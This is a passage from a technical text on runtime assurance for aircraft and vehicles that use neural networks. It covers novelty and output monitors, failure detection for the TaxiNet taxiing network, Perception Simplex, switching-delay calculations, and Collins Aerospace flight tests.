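The main objection to using several monitors is that each one adds code and new ways to fail. If six monitors can each be silent or in alarm, the arbitrator has to handle 64 combinations. Fenn and colleagues warn that deciding between uncertain alarms could require logic so complex that it might itself be a learned function. Assuring the arbitrator would then be at least as hard as assuring the function it is meant to protect.

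A fixed ranking like EVAA's avoids much of this, because six monitors need only six places in the ranking. But even with a ranking, a climb that avoids the ground may lead the aircraft into traffic above, so the designer still has to check how each monitor's manoeuvre affects the hazards the other monitors cover. Brat and Pai require that multiple monitors and their backups not conflict with one another or with the functions they protect.

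Hook and Skoog reply that several simple monitors are easier to verify than a single complex one, and more robust. The extra code is also getting easier to produce, because engineers can write a monitor as a short specification and generate the program from it. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes such monitors for the air-taxi maker Volocopter. The researchers put a translation layer on each side of the monitor to minimize the changes it would need when engineers changed the aircraft's other software. In a test flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station.

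NASA's Langley Research Center has flown generated monitors on drones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) reports that the monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool called CopilotVerifier proved that the generated code matched its specification. Randomised tests and measurements provided the evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

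These tools help most when engineers can state the rule exactly, as they can for a missing GPS signal. For a novelty detector, a proof of this kind would show that the code calculates the score correctly, but engineers would still need experiments to find out whether high scores coincide with the network's errors.

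## What each monitor fails to detect

A novelty detector measures how familiar an input is, and an output monitor measures where the aircraft is going. Neither measures whether the learned function is right. The table shows the resulting errors, assuming a perfect novelty detector, which flags every novel input and no familiar ones.

| | Resulting action is safe | Resulting action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
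| Familiar input | Input monitor: correct. Output monitor: false switch if its safe set is too small | Input monitor: missed detection. Output monitor: missed detection if its measurement is wrong |
| Novel input | Input monitor: false switch. Output monitor: false switch if its safe set is too small | Input monitor: correct. Output monitor: missed detection if its measurement is wrong |

Even a perfect novelty detector is wrong in two of the four cells. The output monitor's entries are the same in both rows because it does not examine the learned function's input. The output monitor fails when its safe set or its measurement of the aircraft's state is wrong.

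### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* to find out how many errors it would miss. They knew which test images were novel, so they rejected exactly those and counted the errors that remained.

The experiments used three standard collections of labelled images as the familiar data and paired each with nine sets of novel images. Three of the nine sets showed objects from classes the network was not trained on, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to make the network misclassify them. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 cases.

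When the novel images showed classes unknown to the network, the perfect novelty detector was right to reject all of them, because the network could not have classified them correctly. In most of these cases, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. When the novel images were altered pictures, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

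The line between familiar and novel pictures is hard to draw because accuracy can fall gradually as brightness increases. One network was right on 93.7% of the original pictures, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. A detector that rejected every picture at twice the brightness would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

The 7% figure depends on how common novel images are in the test. If a fraction q of images are novel, and the network's error rates on familiar and novel images are e_test and e_new, a perfect novelty detector misses this share of all errors:

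(1 − q) · e_test / [(1 − q) · e_test + q · e_new]

A perfect novelty detector would still miss the errors a network makes on familiar images. If the sign-reading network has a tested error rate of 0.1% and a 50% error rate on novel images, and 2% of its images are novel, the detector would miss about 9% of the network's errors. The runway-finding network that Dario and colleagues tested was wrong on about 20% of ordinary images and 82% of images with the heaviest noise. If 2% of its images were that noisy, the detector would miss 92% of the network's errors. Novelty detection is therefore most useful for a network that is already very accurate on familiar data, which supports Brat and Pai's view that the designer must still assure the learned function.

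Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting novel images or on detecting errors. A designer who chooses a monitor by its published novelty scores may therefore pick the wrong one. One easy improvement is to fit the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong, which for one network were only 127 of 50,000. Across the 54 cases, leaving them out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in unjustified rejections.

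### Wrong answers and unsafe paths

A wrong answer on one image may not endanger an aircraft, because the next image may correct it. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore labelled images by what would happen to the aircraft. They worked in the X-Plane flight simulator with a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline, p̂, in metres, and its heading error, θ̂, in degrees. A fixed rule then gives the turn rate:

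u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

For each runway, time of day and cloud type, the researchers calculated the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 8 seconds if TaxiNet kept steering. Every image from such a state counts as a failure image, even if TaxiNet's estimate is accurate. The approach builds on *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), which searched a simulator for image sequences that lead the whole system to fail.

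Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a network to do this calculation, which took about 15 hours in all. They estimate that simulating a path from each of their million sampled states would have taken about 70 days.

Their maps show that the size of TaxiNet's error is a poor predictor of whether the aircraft will run off the runway. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states where TaxiNet's estimate was far off, and ran off from others where the error was small. One possible reason is that errors can cancel in the steering rule. If TaxiNet overstates the offset by 1 metre and understates the heading error by about 1.7 degrees, the steering command is still correct.

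Light and weather did not reliably predict failures either. On a clear morning at Grant County International Airport, TaxiNet misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. From another position, the aircraft failed only at night, because darkness hid the centreline. Overcast skies changed the images but hardly changed the set of failures, because TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before processing them. An input monitor that accepted all morning images and rejected all night images would have missed some failures in the morning and caused some false switches at night.

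The researchers also tried two measures of the network's uncertainty. For the first, they trained five versions of TaxiNet and flagged images on which the versions disagreed. The versions sometimes agreed on a wrong answer before a failure, and sometimes disagreed when the aircraft was safe. The second measure, which is closer to a novelty detector, flags images that would affect the network's weights differently from the training images. It matched the failures better but still misclassified many states. The researchers show these comparisons as maps and give no detection rates.

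### A detector trained on failures

Gupta and colleagues used their failure labels to train another network as an input monitor. They trained it on 240,000 images of three airports in the morning and at night. In tests on late-afternoon images of those airports and two new ones, it detected between 90% and 97% of failure images.

The 2024 version also has a statistical guarantee. With failure labels, engineers can calibrate the detector on failure images instead of familiar ones, and set the threshold so that at least 99.5% of failure images should trigger the alarm. This limits missed detections only if the images in service come from the same source as the calibration images. The table gives results for clear evenings, a time of day absent from the training and calibration data.

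| Airport | In the training data | Failure images detected | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% | 72.3% |

At Eielson and Newark, the detection rate fell below 99.5%, as can happen when conditions change. At San Francisco, the detector missed almost no failures, so nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. It must have flagged more than a quarter of the safe images.

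The remaining misses were mostly at the boundary between safe and failing states, where two almost identical images can lead to different outcomes. The detector also did badly on a runway with yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, because no runway in the detector's training data had such lines. A detector trained on failures can therefore miss a new kind of failure. The labels depend on how TaxiNet steers, so engineers who retrain TaxiNet have to recalculate them.

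Detecting a failure image did not always keep the aircraft on the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues made the system slow the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second each time the detector flagged an image. This cut the share of starting states that led the aircraft off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%, so more than half of the failures remained.

### A guard on the network's own neurons

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tested a monitor of the internal state of a TaxiNet network from Boeing (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They assumed that the 11,108 images they used represented conditions in service. Under that assumption, all the errors they counted were on familiar inputs, so a perfect novelty detector would have caught none of them.

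The researchers divided the aircraft's offset into five bands and its heading into three. The network picked the correct offset band for 62% of the images and the correct heading band for 70%. It placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline in only eight images, but it reported 211 of the 1,972 rightward headings as leftward. It also often failed to report a large offset. In 152 of the 398 images from the outermost band on the left, it placed the aircraft in the centre.

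The guard is a set of rules about the values of neurons in three of the network's later layers. The researchers extracted rules that predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and the guard rejects any image that matches a rule.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Right offset band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Right heading band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
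| Outermost left band reported as centre | 38% | 32% |

According to the counts behind the table, the guard rejected 34% of the images with wrong headings and 11% of those with right ones. That is better than random rejection, but the guard still accepted most of the images with wrong headings.

Păsăreanu and colleagues put these error rates into a probabilistic model of the aircraft to estimate the effect on taxiing. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after repeated rejections. In the model, the guard made the aircraft less likely to stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

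The model also gave a very low probability of aborting, but this depends on the doubtful assumption that each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing, whatever happened to the last one. If the system allows ten attempts, the chance that all ten fail is then about one in 30 million. On a real taxiway, a shadow that caused one rejection would probably still be there in the next image, so aborts would be more common. The researchers did not test the guard on a moving aircraft, real or simulated.

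### When the output monitor shares the error

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of a taxiway's centreline. A neural network estimates from camera images that the offset is 0 metres when the aircraft is 6 metres to the right. An output monitor that uses this estimate will not detect this error, even if engineers have proved its code correct.

A constant error in the estimate leads to exactly this situation. If p is the true offset and e is the network's error, the steering software and the monitor both receive

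p̂ = p + e

The steering software turns the aircraft until p̂ is zero, which happens when p = −e. With an error of −6 metres, the aircraft settles 6 metres to the right, and the monitor reads zero. If the error slowly grew to −9 metres, the aircraft would move off the taxiway while the monitor still read almost zero. More precise steering would only bring the false reading closer to zero.

How accurate an independent source must be depends on the room available. Let L be the limit, r the distance the aircraft may still drift during a recovery, w the largest offset in normal taxiing, and b the source's largest error. The trigger threshold T has to satisfy two conditions:

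T + b + r ≤ L

w + b ≤ T

The first ensures that the backup acts in time even if the source understates the offset. The second prevents false switches when the source overstates it. Both can hold only if

b ≤ (L − r − w) / 2

With a limit of 8 metres, 1 metre for recovery and 2 metres of normal wandering, the source must be accurate to within 2.5 metres. If it is accurate to within 1 metre, the designer could set the threshold at 4.5 metres. At a true offset of 6 metres, the source would read at least 5 metres and the monitor would trigger the switch.

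Satellite navigation can provide a measurement independent of the camera if the airport has an accurate map of its taxiways and the signal is good. Inertial sensors can take over briefly if the signal fails, but their error grows with time. Without either, the designer may have only the camera, and a second algorithm that uses it may be affected by the same glare or dirt on the lens.

### Why not steer by the independent source?

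A source that is good enough to monitor the network may also be good enough to replace it entirely. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a backup that gave the steering rule a simulated satellite position and heading, instead of TaxiNet's estimates, whenever their detector flagged an image. The simulated values had random errors with standard deviations of 1 metre and 1 degree, but using them greatly reduced the set of failing states.

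One reason to use the network alongside a coarser source is that the network can steer more precisely. In the taxiway example, an error of 2.5 metres is acceptable for a monitor but too large for good steering. The network can keep the aircraft close to the centreline while the coarser source keeps it on the taxiway.

One argument for the network is that it can steer when the independent source is unavailable. This argument is weaker if the monitor depends on that source, because losing it takes the aircraft outside its RTA coverage, and under ASTM F3269 the network may no longer be in control. The argument then works only if another assured source can cover the outage.

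### The Collins and Boeing taxiing runs

The 2020 taxiing demonstration that Cofer presents used several independent sources. According to Collins Aerospace's project page, it also used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect in the learned component. The table gives the method and role of each of the four monitors.

| Monitor | Method | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up measured velocity over time | Preferred source of the offset |
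| Computer vision | Finds the centreline from edges and patterns | Takes over if satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | Takes over if the other two are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the images resemble the training data | Helps the aircraft resume after it has slowed or stopped |

A contingency manager used the current offset and the predicted stopping point to choose whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

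The aircraft might wait longer than necessary if the network-confidence monitor wrongly classified an image as novel. It might also resume too early if the monitor wrongly classified an image as familiar, but the other monitors could stop it again.

In addition to the 4 p.m. run with a network trained on morning images, the team did a noon run with a network trained only on afternoon images. In the noon run, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft because of its predicted offset. Cofer credits the monitoring system with these interventions but does not say which source supplied the offset each time.

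These runs tested a bad network with working monitors, and Cofer describes no faults in the monitors' sensors. Such faults could matter because the three sources of the offset are not fully independent. The vision monitor can reset the satellite-based position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision monitor mistook a side marking for the centreline, as TaxiNet did at Grant County, the error could spread to the satellite-based and inertial estimates. Neither Cofer nor Collins describes a trial on a real runway.

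### A simpler check for obstacles

For a network that detects obstacles, the independent source has to find the same obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a source for self-driving cars. A conventional algorithm groups points from LiDAR, a laser scanner, into obstacles and compares them with those the learned system reports. If the learned system has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety software brakes.

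The check can be simpler than the network because it has less to determine. To avoid an obstacle, a car must detect it and measure its distance, but need not identify it as a lorry or a pedestrian. The researchers cite a fatal crash in which a driving system ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing how it classified the person.

Bansal and colleagues analysed the geometry of the laser beams to work out when the algorithm's central step is certain to separate an obstacle from the ground. The condition has the form

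height ≥ k × distance + c

where k and c depend on the scanner and the settings. This gives the distance at which the car is sure to detect an obstacle of a given height, and therefore a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulations, a was 7.5 metres per second squared and L was 0.01 seconds. The researchers calculated a safe speed of 17.71 metres per second for an obstacle 0.75 metres high. That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres, so the guarantee covers only a small part of the scanner's 100-metre range.

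They also tested the algorithm on data recorded by cars from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The 16 scenes, all in clear weather, contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into several parts.

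This result is strong, but the researchers had excluded obstacles too close to the car for the scanner's lowest beam to reach the ground in front of them, and they judged the doubtful cases themselves. Many labels also mark the same vehicle in successive frames, so the test contains far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the researchers removed the vehicle from the learned system's list of obstacles. The outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the first moment if the starting speed was below 17.71 metres per second, but there were more collisions above that speed.

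A taxiing aircraft could use a similar check, since it moves slowly and can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft in flight would need a detector with enough range to allow a turn. The simplification does not work for the runway sign classifier, because the aircraft needs the content of the sign.

### Letting the check use a learned output

The safety software in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it brakes for some obstacles that are not in the car's way. *Synergistic Simplex*, its 2026 successor, gives that software the learned system's lane estimate, which it uses to brake hard for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only release the throttle for one in the next lane.

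The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each of two situations. In every run, the learned system failed to react to a parked obstacle.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

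Both safety designs prevented every collision, but neither completed a route with the obstacle in the car's own lane, because a run ended once emergency braking stopped the car. In a different simulator, where the safety software could send the missed obstacle to the route planner before emergency braking was needed, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

*Synergistic Simplex* also lets a monitor use the output of a learned function that neither feeds the monitored function nor depends on it. The monitor may not use anything that feeds the monitored function, because one error could then make both the function and its monitor wrong. On the taxiing aircraft, for example, a monitor could not rely on a learned image-cleaning step that also supplied the camera network.

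The guarantee still requires the borrowed output to be correct. Suppose the lane and obstacle detectors both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone causes an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing corrects it, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety software. The probabilities of an unsafe action are then

Learned system alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

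Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 0.92, 0.2 and 0.56. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but in this example it nearly triples the risk under Perception Simplex.

The paper's definition of independence covers how data flows between functions, but not whether they tend to fail at the same time. How often both detectors fail together therefore matters more than the definition suggests. In the CARLA tests, one driving model produced both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and laser data. Low sun or a dirty lens could affect both estimates at once, but the tests included neither because the researchers assumed that the sensors worked and the lane estimates were correct.

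## How fast the switch must happen

A monitor can detect an error and still fail to prevent an accident if the backup controller takes over too late. ASTM leaves the designer to work out the latest acceptable time for the switch. Under requirement RTAS-003, the designer must quantify and address every delay "from sensor input to detecting misbehavior through completion of the recovery process". RTAS-008 applies this requirement to the trigger threshold. Recovery time includes the time needed to detect that the aircraft has crossed the threshold, to select, initialise and switch to a backup, and to fly the manoeuvre.

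The main text sets no limit in seconds. Appendix X5 is titled "Example Implementation of Timing and Latency Requirement", but the appendices are not mandatory, so other designs do not have to follow that example.

A universal limit on switching time would make little sense, because different aircraft lose very different amounts of safety margin during the same delay. The F-16 that Hobbs and colleagues describe lost an average of more than 90 feet of altitude every tenth of a second in its dive over Arizona. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, pointed 10 degrees off the centreline, drifts about 9 centimetres sideways in the same time.

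### Where the time goes

The next table gives a possible budget for the survey aircraft as it flies straight at the fence. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Satellite position reaches the monitor | 0.20 s |
| Monitor waits for its next check | 0.10 s |
| Monitor checks the position and selects a backup | 0.02 s |
| Backup waits for its next turn to run | 0.05 s |
| Switch changes over and the control surfaces start to move | 0.05 s |
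| Aircraft rolls from level flight to 30 degrees of bank | 1.00 s |
| Total | 1.42 s |

At 25 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 36 metres in this time, including 25 metres while it rolls. A processor that ran the monitor's check twice as fast would save only a hundredth of a second, or 25 centimetres. Counting the whole one-second roll as delay slightly overstates the delay, because the aircraft starts to turn before it reaches the full bank angle. But if the network has already banked the aircraft 30 degrees the wrong way, the roll takes two seconds and the aircraft covers about 60 metres in total.

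As part of this calculation, ASTM also advises designers to estimate whether and when the aircraft might cross the threshold and the bounds, even when the learned function is flying well within the threshold. The margins should include this estimate.

### The distance that a delay uses up

Suppose an aircraft that can brake, such as a multirotor drone, approaches a limit at speed v, and its backup can slow it at a rate a. In the worst case, the learned function accelerates towards the limit at the same rate a for the whole switching delay τ. During the delay, the aircraft covers

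vτ + aτ²/2

and its speed rises to v + aτ. The backup then needs a braking distance of

(v + aτ)²/(2a) = v²/(2a) + vτ + aτ²/2

The sum of these two distances is how far from the limit the trigger threshold must be:

d = v²/(2a) + 2vτ + aτ²

The delay adds the same distance twice, once while the aircraft speeds up and again while the backup removes the extra speed. With no delay, the formula reduces to the stopping distance of the double integrator. The table gives the trigger distance for a speed of 20 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared.

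| Switching delay | Learned function holds its speed | Learned function accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 40 m |
| 0.2 s | 44 m | 48.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 61.3 m |
| 1 s | 60 m | 85 m |
| 2 s | 80 m | 140 m |

A designer who cannot shorten the delay can cap the aircraft's speed instead. If the threshold has to be 60 metres from the limit, the aircraft can approach at up to 22.5 metres per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds, but only 15.5 metres per second with a delay of one second.

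The survey aircraft cannot brake to a stop, but a bad turn can cost it distance twice in much the same way. In still air, its backup needs 110 metres to turn away from the fence. Suppose the backup always turns right, and the network turns left at the same 30 degrees of bank during a one-second delay. The aircraft gets 25 metres closer to the fence and turns 13 degrees in the wrong direction, and the backup uses another 25 metres to undo those 13 degrees. With R for the turn radius and ω for the rate of turn, and leaving out the time the aircraft takes to roll, the room it needs is

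R(1 + 2 sin ωτ)

which is about 160 metres. A backup that could turn either way would simply continue the network's left turn, and would need only the original 110 metres. In this case, a better choice of manoeuvre saves more room than faster electronics could.

### Between two checks

A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second has no information about what happens between checks. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, accounts for these gaps by looking ahead. Its monitor runs once every Δ seconds and switches to the backup if the robot could leave the safe set within the next 2Δ seconds.

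The look-ahead has to cover two periods because the backup also runs on a schedule. Suppose Δ is 0.1 seconds and the monitor accepts the robot's state at time 0. The monitor cannot intervene until 0.1 seconds, and if it triggers a switch then, the backup may not run for up to another 0.1 seconds. The check at time 0 therefore has to rule out any violation before 0.2 seconds. This rule ensures that the backup runs at least once before the robot leaves the safe set. It keeps the robot safe after that only if the backup can keep the robot in the safe set from any state in it.

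In the braking formula, these two waits add 2Δ to the delay. If everything else takes 0.2 seconds and Δ is 0.1 seconds, the total delay is 0.4 seconds and the trigger distance grows from 48.2 to 56.8 metres. With a check only every half second, the trigger distance would be 95.2 metres.

Some parts of an aircraft need more frequent checks than others. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which adapts SOTER to a widely used set of robot software, argues against wrapping a whole distributed system in a single Simplex module and lets designers build separate ones. Each module has its own checking interval, Δ, so a designer could check a steering function every few hundredths of a second and a route planner once a second.

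### Looking ahead to the wrong boundary

Looking ahead can also fail if the monitor checks for the wrong event. Suppose the survey aircraft's monitor predicts the aircraft's path under the network for the next three seconds and switches to the backup only if that path crosses the fence. At 80 metres from the fence, the predicted path is 75 metres long, so the monitor leaves the network in control. But the backup needs 110 metres to avoid the fence, so the aircraft will cross it whichever controller is flying.

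Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a longer look-ahead does not solve this problem in general, because once breaking a limit has become unavoidable, a system can still pass through any number of states before it happens. The monitor should instead switch before the system leaves the safe set, which they call the recoverable set.

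That rule is safe, but it can switch too early. In one of their examples, the untrusted controller would have left the safe set and returned by itself without breaking a limit, so the switch was unnecessary. Miller and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose the moment of switching. In training, the network earned one point for every time step in which the untrusted controller flew, and lost a large number of points if the vehicle reached an unsafe state. The size of the penalty is

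r_max / [γⁿ(1 − γ)]

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and n is the number of states, which the researchers replaced with the number of time steps in a run. In most of their tasks, γ was 0.995 and a run lasted up to 400 steps, so the penalty was about 1,485 points. No run could earn more than 200 points in total, and a penalty at step 400 would still cancel all 200 after discounting. The best-scoring switch is therefore always a safe one, provided that a safe one exists.

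The researchers compared their learned switch with one based on reachability analysis of the untrusted controller. The table gives results for the starting conditions they used in training.

| Task | Decision time: reachability | Decision time: learned | Untrusted controller in use: reachability | Untrusted controller in use: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car follows another car | 4.9 ms | 3.6 ms | 12% | 54% |
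| Vehicle follows a leader in two dimensions | 40 ms | 3.3 ms | 36% | 53% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 97 ms | 3.4 ms | 78% | 53% |
| Aircraft follows a leader near the ground and buildings | 193 ms | 3.8 ms | 65% | 89% |
| Four vehicles follow a leader | 876 ms | 6.2 ms | 54% | 47% |

Decision time is part of the switching delay. At 25 metres per second, a decision that takes 876 milliseconds uses up 22 metres, or about twice that if the untrusted controller is making things worse. The learned switch is much faster on the larger tasks because it only has to run a small network, however complicated the vehicle's motion is.

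The speed comes with weaker evidence of safety. The theorem covers the best possible switch, which training only approximates. Miller and colleagues tested the network after each round of training and chose from the versions that had stayed safe. The chosen versions caused no violations in 100 random simulated runs of each task, but a switch that failed in 3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing such a test. The reachability switch also had no failures in those random runs, but it let the car get too close in one of three separate car-following runs.

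On an aircraft, the learned switch would be part of the Safety Monitor, so the designer would have to assure a network with more than 500,000 parameters. It would be safer to let the network recommend switching early, while an assured threshold could still trigger the switch at any time.

### Why an input monitor needs more time

An output monitor can act on a single measurement of position and velocity if the measurement is accurate enough. A novelty detector usually has to wait for several frames to avoid false alarms. The wait depends on how rare the designer wants false alarms to be and on how different the novel frames look.

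Suppose the detector compares how probable each frame would be in novel and in familiar conditions. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum, which cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. If a novel frame adds I to the sum on average, the alarm takes about h/I frames. Familiar frames tend to pull the sum down, and the chance that a sequence of them pushes it from zero to h is at most about one in eʰ. False alarms are therefore about eʰ frames apart. If the designer wants B frames between false alarms, h has to be ln B, and the average delay in frames is roughly

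ln(B) / I

I is measured in nats. A typical novel frame worth 0.5 nats multiplies the odds of novelty by about 1.65. At 20 frames a second, ten hours contain 720,000 frames, a number whose natural logarithm is 13.5. At 0.5 nats a frame, the detector therefore needs about 27 frames, or 1.35 seconds.

| Information per novel frame | One false alarm in 10 hours | One false alarm in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
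| 0.1 nats | 6.7 s | 9.0 s |
| 0.5 nats | 1.35 s | 1.8 s |
| 2 nats | 0.34 s | 0.45 s |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about a third to the detection delay. The type of novelty affects the delay far more. Thick fog might provide 2 nats of evidence per frame and trigger the alarm within half a second. Thin haze that provides 0.1 nats per frame would take almost seven seconds to trigger it, during which the survey aircraft flies about 170 metres.

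These figures are illustrative because the formula assumes independent frames, whereas successive frames of real video are not independent. If ten successive frames contain only as much information as one independent frame, the detector has the equivalent of two frames a second, and the 1.35 seconds becomes about 11 seconds. The formula also assumes that the detector is given the probability of each frame under novel conditions. A real detector is trained only on familiar images, so it lacks these probabilities and would normally be slower.

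### Measured delays

In the simulated braking experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, the average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds at 20 frames a second, depending on the type of detector and its settings. With a window of five frames, raising the one-class detector's threshold from 8 to 9 reduced false alarms from two to one in 108 runs, but lengthened the delay from 15 frames to 21.

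Part of the delay came from the test itself. The researchers started counting when the rain setting passed 20, the highest value in the training data, but the rain increased by only 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. Ten frames later it was at most 25 on a scale of 100, so the first "novel" images looked almost the same as familiar ones. A sudden downpour might have triggered the alarm sooner.

The runs were too short to show that false alarms are as rare as an aircraft would need. The familiar run that the researchers describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 total less than 13 minutes of driving. A detector with no false alarms in that time could still plausibly average one every five minutes.

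The detector also has to process each frame before the next arrives 50 milliseconds later. The one-class detector took about 2 milliseconds. The autoencoder took 19 milliseconds when it rebuilt each image five times, 37 for ten times and 75 for twenty. With twenty rebuilds, it would fall 25 milliseconds further behind with every frame, although Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that their methods can run in real time. After 18 frames, its typical detection delay, it would be almost half a second late. It could skip frames to keep up, but would then have less evidence.

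They took these measurements on a 16-core desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and Miller and colleagues used a 2.4 GHz quad-core processor. Neither team timed its method on a flight computer, where the same calculation could take much longer. A designer also has to plan for the longest possible time, but can only estimate it from a desktop test. The driving network in one of Cai and Koutsoukos's experiments usually took 2.5 milliseconds but once took 3.3.

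### When an early warning helps

An input monitor can still be the first to react, because it may start earlier. Let the images become novel at time t_n, and let the learned function give its first harmful command at t_h. If the input monitor needs D_in seconds to raise an alarm and the output monitor D_out, the input monitor is first when

t_h − t_n > D_in − D_out

The input monitor has a delay of 1.35 seconds and the output monitor 0.2 seconds, so the input monitor raises its alarm first only if the novelty begins more than 1.15 seconds before the first harmful command. If haze thickens for ten seconds before the network steers towards the fence, the input monitor raises its alarm almost nine seconds before the output monitor, which gives the survey aircraft about 220 metres of extra room. Glare from a low sun might make the network turn towards the fence at once, in which case the output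 monitor would raise its alarm first. If the glare lasts only three frames, the running sum may never reach its threshold.

An earlier alarm doesn't always make the aircraft safer. If the output monitor has an assured position and the designer has allowed for its delay, the backup will act in time without an input alarm. An early input alarm then offers gentler options, such as slowing down or planning a new route. It matters more when the output monitor relies on an estimate from the same images, because D_out may be infinite. In that case, any input alarm that leaves enough room for a recovery is useful.

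The braking experiment is such a case, since the network was the car's only source of distance measurements. But the researchers stopped each simulation when the detector raised an alarm, so the runs do not show whether a backup could still have avoided the crash.

### The Collins collision-avoidance flights

A monitor has more time if it can check a whole manoeuvre before the aircraft starts it. Collins Aerospace used this approach to test a collision-avoidance network in flight. Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues presented the work in September 2022, and *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines the design.

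A second aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position over ADS-B, the radio system aircraft use for this purpose. When the test aircraft received an alert, the neural network and a conventional backup planner each produced a plan to avoid the intruder. The run-time assurance system predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's own path under each plan. It then checked whether each plan kept the two aircraft far enough apart and chose which one to fly.

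In this arrangement, a bad plan from the network does no harm while the monitor assesses it, because the aircraft has not started to fly it. During the assessment, the aircraft covers only the distance it would have covered anyway, as in the table column where the learned function holds its speed. For example, two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 100 metres per second get 50 metres closer during a half-second assessment.

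An assessment is valid only as far ahead as the system has predicted, and only if the intruder flies roughly as expected. The demonstrations therefore included a new plan to extend the period the assessment covered. They also included several encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. The flights are evidence that the architecture can run on a real aircraft, but they provide little evidence of how quickly it reacts, because Cofer gives no switching times or number of encounters.

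Cofer also reports a formal analysis of the network. It found that the network always turned away from an intruder that was flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away, but failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance the analysis covered. Oncoming aircraft close the gap fastest, so this failure occurs where a monitor would have the least time to replace the network's plan.

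### Taking over smoothly

A fast switch can cause the harmful transients that RTAS-004 forbids. Suppose the network is holding a left bank of 30 degrees when the backup takes over and commands 30 degrees to the right. The command jumps by 60 degrees in one step, and the control surfaces may move to their limits.

A backup that runs while the network is flying can cause a worse jump when it takes over. Many controllers add up past errors to correct a steady drift. Until the switch, the backup's corrections have no effect, so its total keeps growing. If it takes over with that total, it may command a violent manoeuvre to correct an error that no longer matters. The designer can prevent this by resetting the total at the switch or by keeping it in line with what the aircraft is doing.

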